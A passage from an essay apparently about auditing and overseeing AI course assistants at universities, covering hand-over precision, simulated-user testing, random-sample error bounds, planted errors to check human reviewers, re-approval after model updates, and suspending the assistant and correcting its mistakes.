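Precision depends heavily on what share of conversations need a person. Suppose half of 1,000 test conversations do, and the model hands over 450 of those and 50 of the others. Both measures are 90%. In real use, perhaps only 100 conversations in 10,000 need a person. At the same rates, the model hands over 90 of them and 990 of the other 9,900, so precision falls to about 8%. Atreya and colleagues don't report the mix in their hand-over test, so readers can't work out how many needless hand-overs the bank's staff should expect.

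The hand-over test used a set of trigger phrases. A language model should handle new wording far better than a phrase detector, but that test can't measure how much better.

For the classification task, the bank had a language model play about 3,000 synthetic customers, or "digital twins", using transcripts of real phone calls. This let the researchers test thousands of conversations without exposing distressed customers to an unfinished system. Accuracy improved by 20% to 31% over the old phone system, depending on the underlying model. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the improvement was 16%. The two tests differed in other ways, but simulated customers may well be more cooperative than people who are trying to make the agent fail.

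Synthetic students would have similar limits. If a university built them from old emails, they would represent only students who had written to their instructor. The answers treated as correct would come from past decisions, including unfair ones.

The bank also had GPT-4.1 rate the conversations. It agreed with the human raters 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and likely frustration. These were yes-or-no ratings, so guessing could produce around 50% agreement. A university could let a model check whether replies gave the right deadline, but people should read the replies to bereaved students.

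### Checking decisions during term

Few audits of course assistants in real use have been published. The closest is probably *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which classified all 284 messages from 31 conversations with a version of PeteChat that had no guardrails, used on a Python course at Purdue University. A second person independently classified 60 of the messages and largely agreed. Students tested the assistant's limits in 13% of their messages overall, and in 22% of those about homework. The assistant sometimes gave out whole solutions or outdated course information, and the researchers used these findings to redesign it.

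That is a good model for a small audit, but PeteChat was a tutor. There seems to be no published audit of how a deployed assistant handled marks, deadlines or exceptions. The tests of Carolina Guide were small and preceded any wide use, as Torkian and Zhou acknowledge. It refused 12 of 14 unsafe questions, which is consistent with a true refusal rate from about 57% to 98%.

A university can do better by checking a random sample of automatic decisions. Suppose someone checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

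(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The university can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases checked. If the sample contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

This is only partly reassuring. The statistics course gets 320 extension requests a term, so a sample of 300 would mean checking nearly all of them. Fifty such courses would produce 16,000 decisions, and an error rate just under 1% would leave nearly 160 of them wrong. Pooling courses can also hide a local problem. If a bad setting in one course made a tenth of its decisions wrong, a random sample of 300 from all fifty would miss all of those errors more often than not.

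Random samples are worst at finding rare, serious errors. If the assistant mishandles a message about self-harm once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Staff should therefore also check every conversation that mentions danger, every request from a student with a disability adjustment and every case where the assistant told a student she didn't qualify. Conversations that ended abruptly just before a deadline are worth reading too. Errors will be more common in these groups, so the university shouldn't count them in the overall error rate.

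The auditor should decide what the right action was in each case before seeing what the assistant did. Otherwise the assistant's decision could anchor the auditor, as the suggested marks anchored the Greek teachers.

### Complaints and planted errors

Complaints often reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but like grade appeals, they are a poor measure of how many errors there are. If the random sample suggests that about 320 of the 16,000 decisions were wrong, and students made valid complaints about 16, then roughly one error in twenty leads to a complaint. A fall from 16 complaints to 8 could mean that the assistant improved or that students gave up complaining, and staff would need another sample to tell which.

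Human reviewers need checking as well. If a teaching assistant approves every draft the software prepares, the log will show their name beside each decision even if they didn't read the drafts. To test reviewers directly, the software can occasionally show them a draft with a known mistake, such as a new deadline in the wrong week, and record whether they correct it. The software must keep the planted draft from reaching a student even if the reviewer approves it.

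If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the result is a rough guide and too imprecise to judge one teaching assistant by. If 5% of real drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, about 2% of the decisions students receive are still wrong.

Staff should know that the course plants errors in the drafts they review, but not where. If reviewers miss many of these errors, the university should first suspect that they have too many drafts or too little time. Planting errors is fairer than assuming that reviewers catch everything and blaming one of them when a mistake gets through, though some people will find it insulting.

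### When an update needs fresh approval

Test results apply to the version that staff tested. Farinas and colleagues point out that companies update and withdraw the models universities reach over the internet, whereas a model file on the university's own computers stays the same. Because models differ so much in when they escalate, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that developers should measure this behaviour before deployment. So staff should run the fixed set again for each new model, even if the vendor calls it a straightforward improvement.

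Some updates need more than a test. In Internet Policy Review in November 2026, Biranchi Poudyal, who researches AI governance at Charles Darwin University, proposed that universities give fresh academic approval when an update materially changes a system's educational purpose, its influence on assessment or its human oversight. Poudyal's main example is a feedback tool that starts to propose grades. Feedback helps students learn, while grades record what they achieved and often determine whether they progress. The university can't tell from a vendor's improved performance score alone whether it can still justify the grade as a judgement of the student's learning.

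Poudyal would also require a review when the software's role in misconduct decisions changes, or when the human check moves to a later stage. The academic officials responsible for assessment would decide whether the old approval still applies. Technical and procurement staff would supply most of the evidence, and students could help identify harms that others miss.

Vendors update their products constantly, but committees meet only twice a term, so they would struggle to review every change. The EU's AI Act offers a partial answer. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but exempts certain changes that the provider of a continuously learning system planned and documented in advance. A university could similarly approve a list of routine changes beforehand, such as a new model that passes the fixed set, and keep any new power switched off until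 academics had considered it.

For course assistants, the list of triggers should include any new power to act. An assistant that could only explain the late-work rule in September but can move deadlines in January has gained as much authority as one that goes from giving feedback to assigning grades. Existing policies may not cover this. *SUNY's AI Policy Has Two Strategic Blind Spots*, published by On EdTech, criticises the State University of New York for defining an AI system as one that formulates options, which assumes that a person reviews every option before anything happens.

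### Suspending the assistant and putting mistakes right

University policies have started to cover AI failures. United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* calls for monitoring, record-keeping and incident response, and for notice, correction, complaint and appeal where student-facing AI has a high impact. Lander University's provisional policy requires meaningful human review of decisions such as those about academic standing. These commitments are of little use if the assistant fails at 11 p.m. on the night of a deadline and nobody can turn it off.

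Dr Shah should be able to suspend the assistant in her own course immediately, without asking anyone. She is responsible for the decisions, and a needless suspension takes up a few hours of staff time. An academic officer responsible for assessment should have the same power across the university, because one faulty update could affect every course. The IT department can operate the switch, but neither it nor the vendor should be the only one allowed to decide. Turning the assistant back on should take longer than turning it off, since someone has to find the cause and rerun the tests first.

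When the university suspends the assistant, it can withdraw the assistant's permission to change dates but let it keep answering questions, as long as the answers aren't the problem. Students need a notice with details of whom to ask instead, and staff need to take over every pending request.

The university then has to find everyone the mistake affected. If the log includes the version of the rule and the assistant's replies, staff can search for every student who got the same wrong answer. They should write to all of them, including those who haven't complained. Suppose the assistant gave the wrong deadline for two days. The message might read:

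> On 4 and 5 March, the course assistant told you that problem set 4 was due on Friday, but it was due on Thursday. We have removed the late penalty from your work, and you don't need to do anything. If this mistake affected you in another way, for example because you decided not to hand the set in, please write to Dr Shah, who can arrange another chance. We have corrected the date and stopped the assistant from answering questions about deadlines while we find out what went wrong.

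Students who were given an extension by mistake should normally keep it if they have relied on it. A person should reassess any wrong mark, and if the final results have already gone to the registrar, the university should start the correction instead of waiting for each student to appeal.

Before the assistant starts answering questions about deadlines again, staff should add the request it got wrong to the fixed test set, in several wordings.
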